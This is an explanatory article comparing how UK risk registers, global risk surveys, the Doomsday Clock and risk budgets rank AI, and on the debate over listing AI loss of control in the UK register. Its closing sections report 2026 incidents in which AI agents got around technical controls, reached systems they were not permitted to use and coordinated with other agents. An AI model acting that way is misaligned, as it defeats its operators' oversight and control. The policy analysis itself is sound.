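# AI in government risk registers, global risk reports and the Doomsday Clock

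## The documents compared and the questions they answer

Governments, international organisations and groups of scientists regularly publish assessments of the dangers facing a country or the world. Many now cover artificial intelligence (AI) alongside pandemics, war, extreme weather and other hazards, but they differ widely in where they place it among them.

The grid of emergencies that the UK government published in July 2026 has no scored entry for AI. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* instead lists AI among the slow-moving problems that officials assess by a separate method. Respondents to the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord gave AI about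 a 1 in 10 chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential within a century, the highest figure for any cause in his table. MichaelA discusses that estimate in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

AI is missing, nearly last, fifth or first, depending on the document. The documents are of different kinds, and the people who produced them were not all estimating the same thing.

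### Five kinds of document

A risk register is a list of hazards, all scored by the same method so that planners can compare them. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The public version is for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary groups. According to the 2023 edition, government departments and local resilience forums (the bodies that coordinate emergency planning in each area) use the classified version. New editions have no fixed timetable. The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

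For each risk, officials score a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of that risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The pandemic scenario is an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population. According to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the department responsible for a risk scores it, and panels drawn from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the score.

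Each scenario gets two scores, likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens within a set period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much faster. The pandemic scenario, for example, has a likelihood of between 5% and 25%, the fourth of five bands. Impact is how much harm the scenario would cause, on a scale from 1 to 5. The UK government bases it on seven kinds of consequence, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. In 2026 officials raised the impact score for a failure of the drinking water supply to 5, or "catastrophic", after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than they had expected.

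This scoring applies only to acute risks. An acute risk is a discrete, time-bound event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuous, long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria slowly become harder to treat, is one example, and the UK government also classes AI as a chronic risk. A separate government document, the *Chronic risks analysis*, covers 26 chronic risks. They also enter the register indirectly, because a department that owns an acute risk has to show how chronic risks interact with it and make it worse.

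Other countries keep similar lists. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* also uses scenarios to assess impact and likelihood. Provinces, municipalities, Indigenous organisations and academics join federal departments in the assessment sessions.

An opinion survey starts from people's impressions, with no worked-out scenario behind them. The best-known one in this field is the Global Risks Perception Survey, run every year by the World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the annual Davos meeting. The Forum says the resulting report is meant to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term priorities. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026 Appendix A* defines a "global risk" as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources.

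Appendix B of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* describes the survey. In August and September 2025, the Forum collected 1,302 usable responses from its network in business, government, academia, international organisations and civil society. Of those respondents, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk, meaning its likely global impact over a stated period, on a scale from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Someone who expects AI to do little damage by 2028 but a great deal by 2036 might enter a 2 and then a 6. The Forum ranks the risks by the simple average of their ratings.

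For 2026, the Forum asks each respondent to pick the single risk most likely to present a material global crisis, and ranks the risks by number of picks. AI came 8th, chosen by 4% of respondents. The ranking for the two years to 2028 instead uses the average rating from everyone who gave one, which is why AI can rank higher for 2026 than for the two-year period in the same report.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 methodology* describes a survey of the general public that the foundation carries out every two years with the polling company Gallup. The 2025 wave reached 143,459 people.

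The Doomsday Clock represents a board's judgement of how close humanity is to destroying itself, with midnight as the catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publisher founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists, created the Clock in 1947. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, whose members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, sets the time every year after consulting a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin wants to reach the general public, policy makers and scientists. In January 2026 the board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

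The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the Doomsday Clock a metaphor, and its "85 seconds" is not a measurement. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in *The Doomsday Clock*, an interview with The Walrus, that the board does not get the time by feeding data into a computer. The board sets a single time by weighing nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI together, so the Clock does not rank AI against the other threats. Any view of AI's relative importance has to come from the written statement.

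In a scientific review, researchers read the published evidence on a question and report what it supports, usually at the request of governments or a scientific academy. The model for such reviews is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which publishes a major assessment every several years. Among other things, it estimates how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. Ord recounts in *The Precipice Revisited* that the IPCC's "likely" range was long 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a two-thirds chance that the true value lay inside it, until the latest assessment narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. Reviews typically produce findings like this, with a stated degree of confidence, but such a range doesn't show whether climate change is "worse" than AI.

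The last kind of document is about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The word "permanent" matters a great deal here. Covid was not an existential catastrophe, although Ord writes that it may have killed more than 25 million people. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even if it killed nobody. (Philosophers still argue over the exact definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the options, including whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value.)

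A risk budget is a table that divides the estimated probability of existential catastrophe among its causes. Ord, for instance, estimates about 1 in 10 for AI, about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 in total. He offered these figures as personal estimates, meant only to be of the right order of magnitude. Budgets like this have no publication schedule or official standing. They can help people decide where to put their money or their careers, and MichaelA considers what Ord's numbers would imply for both.

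Most people who write risk budgets are longtermists, who hold that effects on people far in the future are a main consideration in deciding what matters now. To a longtermist, a plague that kills everyone is vastly worse than one that kills 99% of people, because the survivors of the second could still be followed by thousands of generations. Ord said in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that many people, if asked, would say the long-term future matters as much as the present, but that they don't act as if it does.

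### The five kinds side by side

The table below uses the main example of each kind: the UK register, the Forum's severity ratings, the Doomsday Clock, the IPCC's assessments and Ord's table.

| Kind of document | What harm counts | Harm to whom | Over what period | What number or rank results | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Casualties, lost services, economic cost and other damage from one defined emergency | The UK and its interests overseas | Five years, or two for malicious acts | Two scores from 1 to 5, plotted on a grid | Government departments, with challenge from outside experts |
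| Opinion survey | Damage to populations, the economy or environmental resources | The world | Two years and ten years | An average from 1 to 7, then a rank | 1,105 leaders and experts |
| Judgement of a board | Global catastrophe from human technology | Humanity and the planet | None stated; the board sets the time yearly | One clock time for all threats together | A board of specialists |
| Scientific review | Whatever the review's terms cover | Depends on the subject; for climate, the world | Depends on the subject; often decades | Findings, some as ranges with a stated confidence | Researchers assessing published evidence |
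| Risk budget | Extinction or another permanent loss of potential | Humanity, including all future generations | 100 years | A probability for each cause | One author |

The UK register places a likely but moderate emergency and an unlikely but catastrophic one in different parts of its grid. This does not produce a single ranking, so someone has to decide how to weigh likelihood against severity.

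### Three hazards in three orders

People can agree on every relevant fact and still produce different rankings. An invented example shows how.

Suppose everyone agrees that in any five-year period a great flood has a 20% chance of happening, a crop blight 3% and a laboratory-made virus 0.1%. They also agree that the flood could not kill all of humanity, but that the blight, if it happened, would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, and the virus, if it happened, a 1 in 20 chance.

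A planner who ranks by likelihood puts the flood first, the blight second and the virus last. (A real register would score impact as well, and the virus would do much better there.)

Now ten people rate the severity of each hazard over the next ten years, from 1 to 7. All ten give the flood a 3 and the blight a 5. They hold the same beliefs about the virus but rate it differently. Four imagine the virus spreading and give it a 7. The other six reason that it almost certainly won't appear within ten years and give it a 2. The virus's average is (4 × 7 + 6 × 2) / 10 = 4, so the blight ranks first, the virus second and the flood last.

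A third person wants the probability of extinction over a century, or twenty five-year periods. If the odds stay constant and the periods are independent, the chance that the virus appears at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Multiplying this by the 1 in 20 chance that the virus would cause extinction gives about 1 in 1,000. The blight is far more likely to strike (1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%), but its chance of causing extinction if it does is 1 in 100,000, which gives about 1 in 220,000. The flood is nearly certain within the century but adds nothing to the probability of extinction.

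| Hazard | Chance within five years | Average severity over ten years | Chance of extinction within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 20% (1st) | 3 (3rd) | 0 (3rd) |
| Crop blight | 3% (2nd) | 5 (1st) | About 1 in 220,000 (2nd) |
| Laboratory-made virus | 0.1% (3rd) | 4 (2nd) | About 1 in 1,000 (1st) |

Each hazard comes first in one column, and nobody has made a mistake. A gap between two published ranks therefore does not, alone, show whether the people behind them agree or disagree about the hazard. The six low raters might have written the same 2 if they had believed that nobody could ever make such a virus, and the average would still have been 4.

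## How the UK National Risk Register scores hazards and where AI appears

A risk can appear on the UK's grid only if it has a defined event, a period in which the event might happen and an estimate of the damage. Officials have not published such a scenario for AI. They treat AI as a pressure that makes other risks worse, so it appears in the register mainly through cyber attacks, which have scores.

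### From a scenario to a square on the grid

The scores in the public register come from the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Experts help the responsible department write each reasonable worst-case scenario, and panels challenge the scores by looking for gaps in the evidence, uncertainties and inconsistencies. The full assessment completed in autumn 2022 drew on 25,000 pieces of data, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023). Officials have since adopted a process that the *National Risk Register* (2025) calls dynamic, in which they can revise a single risk whenever the evidence changes.

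The department estimates the likelihood of an accident or natural hazard from data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the result into a percentage. Each percentage falls into one of five bands. The table shows these bands alongside two of the measures used in the impact score.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
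|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The verbal labels for likelihood can mislead. In the 2026 guide, the UK government calls the 5–25% chance of a pandemic "high", but British intelligence analysts, whose scale officials use for attacks, call the same range "highly unlikely". Every risk in the register is fairly improbable, so a one-in-ten chance is high compared with the rest.

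The likelihood scores are also harder to compare because officials assess attacks over two years, but accidents and natural hazards over five. The shorter period makes attacks look somewhat less likely by comparison. Suppose a cyber attack has a 12% chance of happening within two years. If the danger stays constant, its chance over five years is 1 − 0.88²·⁵, or about 27%, which would move it from the 5–25% band into the top one.

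Officials score a scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven kinds of consequence: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, international relations and people's behaviour. Each score depends on how far the harm reaches, how bad it is and how long it lasts. Officials then combine the seven scores into one number, and the UK government says in the 2026 guide that the most severe consequences largely determine this number. A scenario with few deaths can therefore score highly if it shuts down enough services.

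The top score has no upper limit, so a scenario that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 2 million both get a 5 for deaths. The scoring also focuses on harm inside the UK, even when the event happens elsewhere.

### Pandemics, water, blackouts and nuclear war

In the 2026 edition, a pandemic and the loss of drinking water are the most likely of the risks with catastrophic impact, each with a likelihood of 5–25%. The government does not publish an overall ranking, but readers tend to make one from the grid. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), a summary for people who plan for business disruption, presents these two risks as the most severe facing the country. In the guide, officials also list 12 groups of "most significant" risks, which range from pandemics to snow and do not include AI.

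| Risk | Impact in 2025 | Impact in 2026 | Likelihood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 | 5 | 5–25% |
| Loss of drinking water | 1 | 5 | 5–25% |
| National power outage | 5 | 5 | Below 5% |
| Terrorist attack in a public place | 3 | 4 | Above 25% |
| Digital resilience failure | New in 2026 | 4 | 5–25% |
| Nuclear miscalculation abroad | 4 | 4 | 1–5% |
| Cyber attacks on infrastructure | 3 | 3 | 5–25% |
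| AI | No score | No score | No score |

The water entry rose from the bottom of the impact scale to the top in eighteen months because of the new analysis of essential services, not because the water system had become that much more fragile. A low score, or no score, anywhere on the risk matrix depends on how much analysis officials have done so far as well as on the danger itself.

A national blackout would be catastrophic because it would quickly spread to water, communications and transport. Officials updated this entry after the 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal. The register gives only a 4 to nuclear miscalculation, in which a country wrongly believes that an attack is coming and strikes first.

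The nuclear score is low because of the scenario chosen. In the Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, from an earlier edition, the reasonable worst case is a limited nuclear war between two other states. Officials describe the casualties in the affected region as catastrophic and expect famine there. The UK would face much higher food prices, large aid costs and perhaps many refugees. Because the scoring concentrates on those domestic effects, a blackout in the UK scores higher than a nuclear war abroad. The "4" doesn't show what officials think of nuclear war in general.

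The likelihood of this nuclear scenario also fell by one band, from 5–25% in the 2023 and 2025 editions to 1–5% in 2026. The guide contains no explanation for the change.

### How AI affects risks that have scores

AI's effect on risk scores is clearest for cyber attacks. The UK government says in the 2026 guide that AI can automate attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people carry them out. Under the scoring method, this increase in attackers' capability should raise the likelihood score.

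The grid is too coarse to show this reliably. Each likelihood band covers roughly a fivefold range, so AI could raise the chance of an attack from 6% to 24% without changing its score. Cyber attacks on infrastructure stayed in the same square, with moderate impact and 5–25% likelihood, in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions. AI may still have made a difference, because defences may have improved at the same pace or the likelihood may have risen within the band. The square is also an average of several sensitive scenarios, so a change in one could go unnoticed. A reader cannot tell from the grid how much of the danger officials attribute to AI.

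The government made the connection to AI more openly when it added seven new risks in the July edition. The Cabinet Office's press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), announced that they include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, which it presented in the context of a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI.

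Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes three cyberattack scenarios. In the first, attackers break into one or more data centres and steal data. Recovery takes days to weeks, but restoring all the information could take years. In the second, destructive software leaves a water company unable to see or control its own systems, which disrupts supplies to a large population, possibly for months. The third compromises police investigations and cuts officers off from intelligence. The register gives all three a 5–25% likelihood and a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths. As the magazine describes them, none of the scenarios depends on attackers using AI.

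"Digital resilience failure" is less directly connected to AI. Officials reason that advances in technology, including AI, have made the country dependent on vulnerable systems. They modelled the entry on the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not AI, crashed computers in many countries. Its scores are also among the least certain. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government puts its likelihood anywhere from 1% to above 25% and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic, which covers three of the five possible scores on each scale.

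At every update, departments must show how chronic risks affect their acute ones. The UK government names AI, climate change and reliance on global supply chains among the chronic risks covered. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, told Parliament that the government also encourages policy makers to identify linked and compound risks at each update. An AI-assisted attack during a heatwave would be one example.

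Climate change shows how the rule is supposed to work. It has no acute entry of its own, but heatwaves and floods do, and a department can ask how much worse a warmer climate makes them. The rule works the same way when AI helps someone attack a water company, but it does not cover harms that only AI could cause. For example, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human oversight and regaining control is hard or impossible, has no published acute entry. The rule therefore does not require any department to consider it unless it affects some other risk.

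### The separate analysis of chronic risks

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science do not score AI in their *Chronic risks analysis*. They argue that estimates of probability and impact work less well for risks that are systemic and lasting. This is reasonable for much of what the document covers. Climate change and AI's effects on jobs, for example, are already happening, so it makes little sense to estimate the chance that they will happen within five years. The argument is weaker for a sudden event that AI might cause, since an event can have a likelihood even if nobody knows it well.

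The two offices gathered published evidence on each risk and asked academics and officials to challenge it. They then used workshops and existing government scenarios to consider how the risk might develop. Finally, they mapped which risks make which others worse. The document gives each risk a few pages of prose describing the current situation, some possible futures and examples of what the government is doing. It gives no likelihood or impact scores, so readers can't use it to tell whether officials consider AI a bigger problem than the other risks it covers, such as plant pests.

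The AI chapter concentrates on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. The UK government says there that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. Its list of harms is long and mostly familiar:

- biased outputs that lead to unfair decisions
- tampering with the data that models learn from
- breaches of privacy and copyright
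- convincing disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse material
- lost jobs, and lower income tax revenue as a result
- greater inequality between countries and higher energy use

In the short term, officials expect AI-generated disinformation to increase distrust of government and the media, and freely available models to help less sophisticated attackers. For the longer term, they are uncertain how many jobs AI will displace and whether countries will enter an AI arms race that makes agreement on misuse harder.

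The chapter does not describe loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. In nearly all its examples, someone misuses AI, an AI system makes mistakes, or AI works as intended and disrupts the economy. However, its definition of the risk mentions that advances may outpace safety measures, and its list of remedies includes the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

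Officials also drew a diagram linking AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, including organised crime and fraud. The two acute risks are cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The link to these weapons takes up one line on the diagram and is there because frontier AI might help someone design a bioweapon. A biological attack can be far more lethal than the register's cyber scenarios, so this is probably the most serious route from AI to mass death in these government documents.

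The *Chronic risks analysis* counts each risk's connections, which is the closest it comes to ranking them. The weakening of international institutions directly affects more risks and vulnerabilities than any other chronic risk. Threats from hostile states have the most connections overall, including 11 to acute risks, and terrorism, cyber security and climate change tie for second. The UK government does not name AI among the most connected risks. However, the count measures only how widely a risk spreads, and a single connection to a biological attack could matter more than ten to milder harms.

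The document also extends much further into the future than the register. Officials suggest an exercise in which an organisation combines several chronic risks into a scenario and follows it from one year ahead to twenty years or more. In their example, AI-designed ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) spreads while a shortage of skilled workers leaves many firms unable to defend themselves. Officials tell groups to start by rejecting nothing as too improbable, so a group could raise an AI catastrophe. But they also advise groups to rein in discussions that become too utopian or dystopian, because the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad. That advice would tend to steer the discussion back towards milder outcomes.

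### How the wording on AI changed

Officials removed chronic risks from the 2023 edition of the register to make it easier for emergency planners to use. They said the government was examining AI as another risk, with implications for both chronic and acute risks. Their two examples were more misinformation and disinformation, and a less competitive economy if the UK handled AI badly.

The UK government also gave AI its own box in 2023, alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. It used most of the box to discuss policy, promising a global summit on AI safety and a central team to identify and monitor AI risks. It also acknowledged uncertainty about how far AI would transform society, but did not describe a specific disaster.

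The January 2025 edition, published seventeen months after the previous one, repeated the passage with the two examples word for word. Officials dropped the box and listed AI as one of 26 chronic risks, under the title "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)".

By July 2026, the emphasis had moved from general worries about information and the economy to a specific way AI makes an existing emergency more likely, though AI's classification stayed the same. In the guide to the new edition, the UK government listed "technology and AI" among seven areas that needed more attention and gave cyber attacks as the example. It said that it continues to monitor how AI affects the risks in the register.

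### What the public register leaves out

The register is a selection, and officials say so. They do not try to list every danger. They choose a representative range, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. A hospital that can cope with a long blackout can cope whether a storm, a hostile state or an AI system caused it. On this approach, a missing entry need not mean that officials think the danger is negligible. (The approach works less well for a danger whose consequences are unlike those of anything on the list.)

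The register also has gaps because some information is secret. Officials based the 2023 edition directly on the classified assessment for the first time, and said they had left out highly sensitive information in only a small number of cases. In 2026 the UK government again said that some highly sensitive areas are unpublished or have no individual entry. The 2025 edition, for instance, describes a conventional military attack on the UK mainland but does not place it on the grid.

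Officials also group some sensitive risks and plot only their average. If one scenario had an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1, and another scored 3 on both, the register would show a single risk with an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 2. Readers would not learn that one of the scenarios was catastrophic.

The public grid has no AI entry, but the classified National Security Risk Assessment might. According to the UK government, officials removed chronic risks from both the classified assessment and the public register, so if they regard AI only as a chronic risk, it has no score in either. A classified AI entry would have to be an acute scenario that officials chose not to publish. That is possible, but nothing in the public documents suggests that one exists.

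The *Chronic risks analysis* was classified when the January 2025 register came out. For almost six months, the public could see that the government had assessed AI as a chronic risk but could read only the title of the assessment. The published version lists end-to-end encryption among the 26 risks, but officials are withholding the chapter on it while they review their analysis.

The government also assesses AI outside both documents. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told Parliament in February 2026 that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register that does include loss-of-control scenarios.

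## The dispute over listing loss of control of AI in the UK register

On 20 February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include scenarios for loss of control of AI. Dan Jarvis replied five days later but did not say whether it would. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that the government keeps the register's risks under review, that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had loss-of-control scenarios in its own AI risk register. The next edition of the national register, published in July, had no scored entry for loss of control.

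The public knows very little about DSIT's register. Jarvis told Parliament that it covered AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. He did not say whether the department scored those risks, who read the results, or who would act if one of the loss-of-control scenarios happened.

It was also unclear whether officials agreed on what "loss of control" meant. On the same day in February, an MP asked DSIT how it defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there, replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the AI Security Institute was studying it. In his answer, available on Parallel Parliament, he also mentioned up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow people's goals, but he did not define the term.

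The disagreement is about whether loss of control belongs on the list that emergency planners use. No minister denied the danger, and in November 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra had already listed it among the AI Security Institute's concerns, in another answer on Parallel Parliament. Complaints that the register neglects AI go back at least to August 2023, when Darren Jones, a Labour MP then in opposition, wrote that the new edition "barely mentioned" AI. Tech Monitor reported that Jones also wanted a subcommittee of the National Security Council to track the risk.

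### What an entry would bring

Most of the benefit of listing loss of control would come from an entry in the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which the public register summarises. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the assessment's method, says that every risk in the assessment has a lead department, which writes the scenario and, in most cases, also leads the planning and response. The UK government confirms in its resilience action plan that it plans for every risk in the assessment through a lead department.

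The most serious risks get more preparation. In an update on its response to the COVID-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) reported that the Cabinet Office and the responsible department had written an operational plan for each catastrophic risk. Each plan sets out roughly when the Cabinet Office would take over the response. If a risk's impact score rises substantially, officials also make it a priority for national exercises.

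So if officials rated loss of control as catastrophic, named people would have to settle difficult questions in advance. They might have to decide, for example, who could order a data centre to disconnect an AI system, or how to reach the developer of a system running abroad. DSIT may have done some of this through its own register, but that isn't clear from Jarvis's answer.

Listing a risk doesn't guarantee good planning for it. The government had put pandemic influenza in the top tier of the assessment since 2010. In 2016 it ran an exercise called Cygnus, which showed that its plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. According to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the UK had still not acted on the exercise's central lessons when Covid arrived.

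### Criticism of the method

The Lords committee also gave an example of officials choosing the wrong scenario. In the 2017 register, officials listed pandemic flu separately from new infectious diseases. They estimated that flu could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but that a new disease, such as a novel coronavirus, could kill up to 100. By 18 November 2021 the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths with Covid as a listed cause. Officials had listed and scored the risk of a new disease, but the scenario they used was far too small.

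A loss-of-control entry could fail in the same way. If the reasonable worst case were an AI agent that disrupts one company for a week, planners would prepare for that and might think they had dealt with the problem. The committee proposed presenting several scenarios whenever a risk could unfold in different ways. Three former chief scientific advisers to the government had told it that this needed attention.

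The committee also objected to the assessment's two-year time limit, which then applied to every risk. It concluded that officials were underrating unlikely and slow-building risks, and that their assessments of fast-changing ones would soon be outdated. Witnesses from an Alan Turing Institute programme wanted officials to assess the "velocity" of a risk, or how quickly it can go from unlikely to likely. The committee asked for a five-year period, annual reviews (more frequent for fast-moving risks) and a separate 15-year assessment of chronic, unlikely and especially serious risks. Officials have since adopted the five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, and they can now update a single risk at any time. Both changes would make it easier to include loss of control.

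The Royal Academy of Engineering reached similar conclusions about scenarios in a review that the Cabinet Office commissioned in January 2021. The Academy consulted more than 130 people and organisations involved in the assessment. It warned that different versions of a risk can need different responses, and that a single scenario can hide the combined likelihood of all the versions.

The second problem could matter a lot for AI. Suppose there are ten separate ways to lose control of an AI system, each with a 0.6% chance of happening within five years. Each alone would fall in the register's second-lowest likelihood band. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.994¹⁰, or about 6%, which is two bands higher.

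The Academy also proposed an alternative that relies much less on likelihood. Officials would consider a range of scenarios for each risk and list the harms, separating harms common to many emergencies from harms specific to that risk. They would then judge how well prepared the country is for each harm, and plot impact against preparedness. For loss of control, a power cut would be a shared harm, while having to find and shut down many copies of the same AI system would be a specific one. Officials would have to agree that the chance of losing control is above zero, but they would not have to estimate it.

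But another of the Academy's 13 recommendations favours the government's position. The Academy advised that the assessment should concentrate on acute risks and that officials should assess chronic risks through a separate but linked process. The government later adopted this arrangement, and Jarvis relied on it in his answer. The arrangement justifies leaving out loss of control only if loss of control is a chronic risk.

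The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, criticised the reliance on a single reasonable worst case. Paul Taylor, a trustee of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said the report had highlighted "strategic flaws" in how the UK assesses risks.

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report and accepted many of its recommendations, but rejected two. It also defended using one consistent method for both attacks and accidents as a strength. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*, the Academy's findings contributed to changes in the 2023 assessment and register.

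The UK government replied to the Inquiry by promising a review, starting in late 2025, of how to make additional scenarios more prominent. It also began work with the Academy on a pilot of the preparedness approach. In the July 2026 register, officials still plotted reasonable worst cases by likelihood and impact.

### Objections to an entry

To write an entry, officials would have to choose a specific scenario. "Loss of control" could describe an AI agent that ignores its instructions for an afternoon or a system that nobody can ever shut down. Experts who disagree about which scenarios are realistic will also disagree about the reasonable worst case. The House of Lords Library notes that the routes to loss of control that experts have identified are theoretical, and that its likelihood and impact are uncertain.

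DSIT had already written some scenarios by February 2026, which weakens this objection. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the Government Office for Science had also developed a set of possible AI futures to help officials make more robust policy. Those futures are broad, though, and a register entry needs a defined emergency.

The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) is a closer precedent, as it applied the UK's method to AI in Australia. Sixty-four experts assessed five national-scale threats, including AI agents acting unreliably. An unreliable agent is a milder problem than one that escapes control, but the experts were at least able to use the method.

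Likelihood is harder to score, because neither the method for accidents nor the one for attacks suits loss of control very well. There is no long record of cases to count. Officials weigh intent when they score attacks, but it's hard to say what intent would mean for an AI system, let alone measure it. The Lords committee found that estimates for some risks were uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and doubted that anyone could use the grid to set priorities in such cases. A tenfold uncertainty would spread a risk over two or three of the register's five bands.

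However, officials have published other entries that were just as uncertain. Their estimate for digital resilience failure also covers three bands, though they could base that scenario on a real event, the CrowdStrike outage. The lack of a comparable event is a better reason for leaving out loss of control than uncertainty alone.

Another argument is that the cause of an emergency often doesn't matter much. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, a specialist in communicating risk, told the Lords committee that the knock-on effects of different disasters are often very similar. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, wanted the country to be able to deal with the effects of any disaster. An AI agent that broke into a water company's systems might do much the same damage as the human attackers already in the register, and the same plans would help.

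A longer list can also be less useful. The public register had 38 risks in 2020 and now has 87 standalone risks, and the committee already thought in 2021 that the classified assessment was too long to be useful.

The committee largely agreed that officials should plan around common consequences. But it also wanted a smaller list of risks that would have very serious consequences or need specialised planning. Loss of control would belong on that list if ordinary emergency plans would not work against it. A blackout plan, for instance, assumes that engineers can fix a fault once they find it. If an AI system kept undoing their repairs, the plan would be much less useful.

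### What changed after the summer of 2026

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all reported incidents. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September that agents had got around technical controls and accessed real-world systems they were not supposed to reach. Some had also coordinated with other agents.

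Narayan, by then the minister for AI, pointed out that all of the incidents began in testing or development environments, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. He thought that existing good security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. But he said that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cyber security standards, so compliance had evidently not been enough.

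The incidents are only limited evidence about a lasting loss of control. The AI Security Institute, for example, stopped all relevant activity once it detected its own incident. But the incidents do matter for the likelihood problem, because safety engineers often learn about rare accidents from near misses, and officials now had some to study.

In the same statement, Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes. The first covers AI biosecurity, and the second will prepare the government to respond when AI agents cause incidents. He did not mention the register or say how the money would be split.

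More measures followed on 12 October. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government named loss of control as a risk to essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It described this as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", which roughly defines the term. Narayan had not given a definition in March.

Ministers said they would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect those services, and would look at how organisations could report near misses. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute had begun work on how to respond to incidents involving agents. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but new legal duties were still some way off.

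The October announcement also weakens the argument for relying on general-purpose plans. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and said the response would require new expertise and capabilities. This appears to be the kind of risk for which the Lords committee wanted specialised planning.

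Andy Burnham, the prime minister, went further in evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's summary, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not be sure of controlling. He called for an international agreement under which, among other things, people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It resembles the subcommittee Jones had asked for three years earlier.

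The AI Security Institute (2026) had briefed Burnham on the risks in a letter dated the day before, which his office published. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

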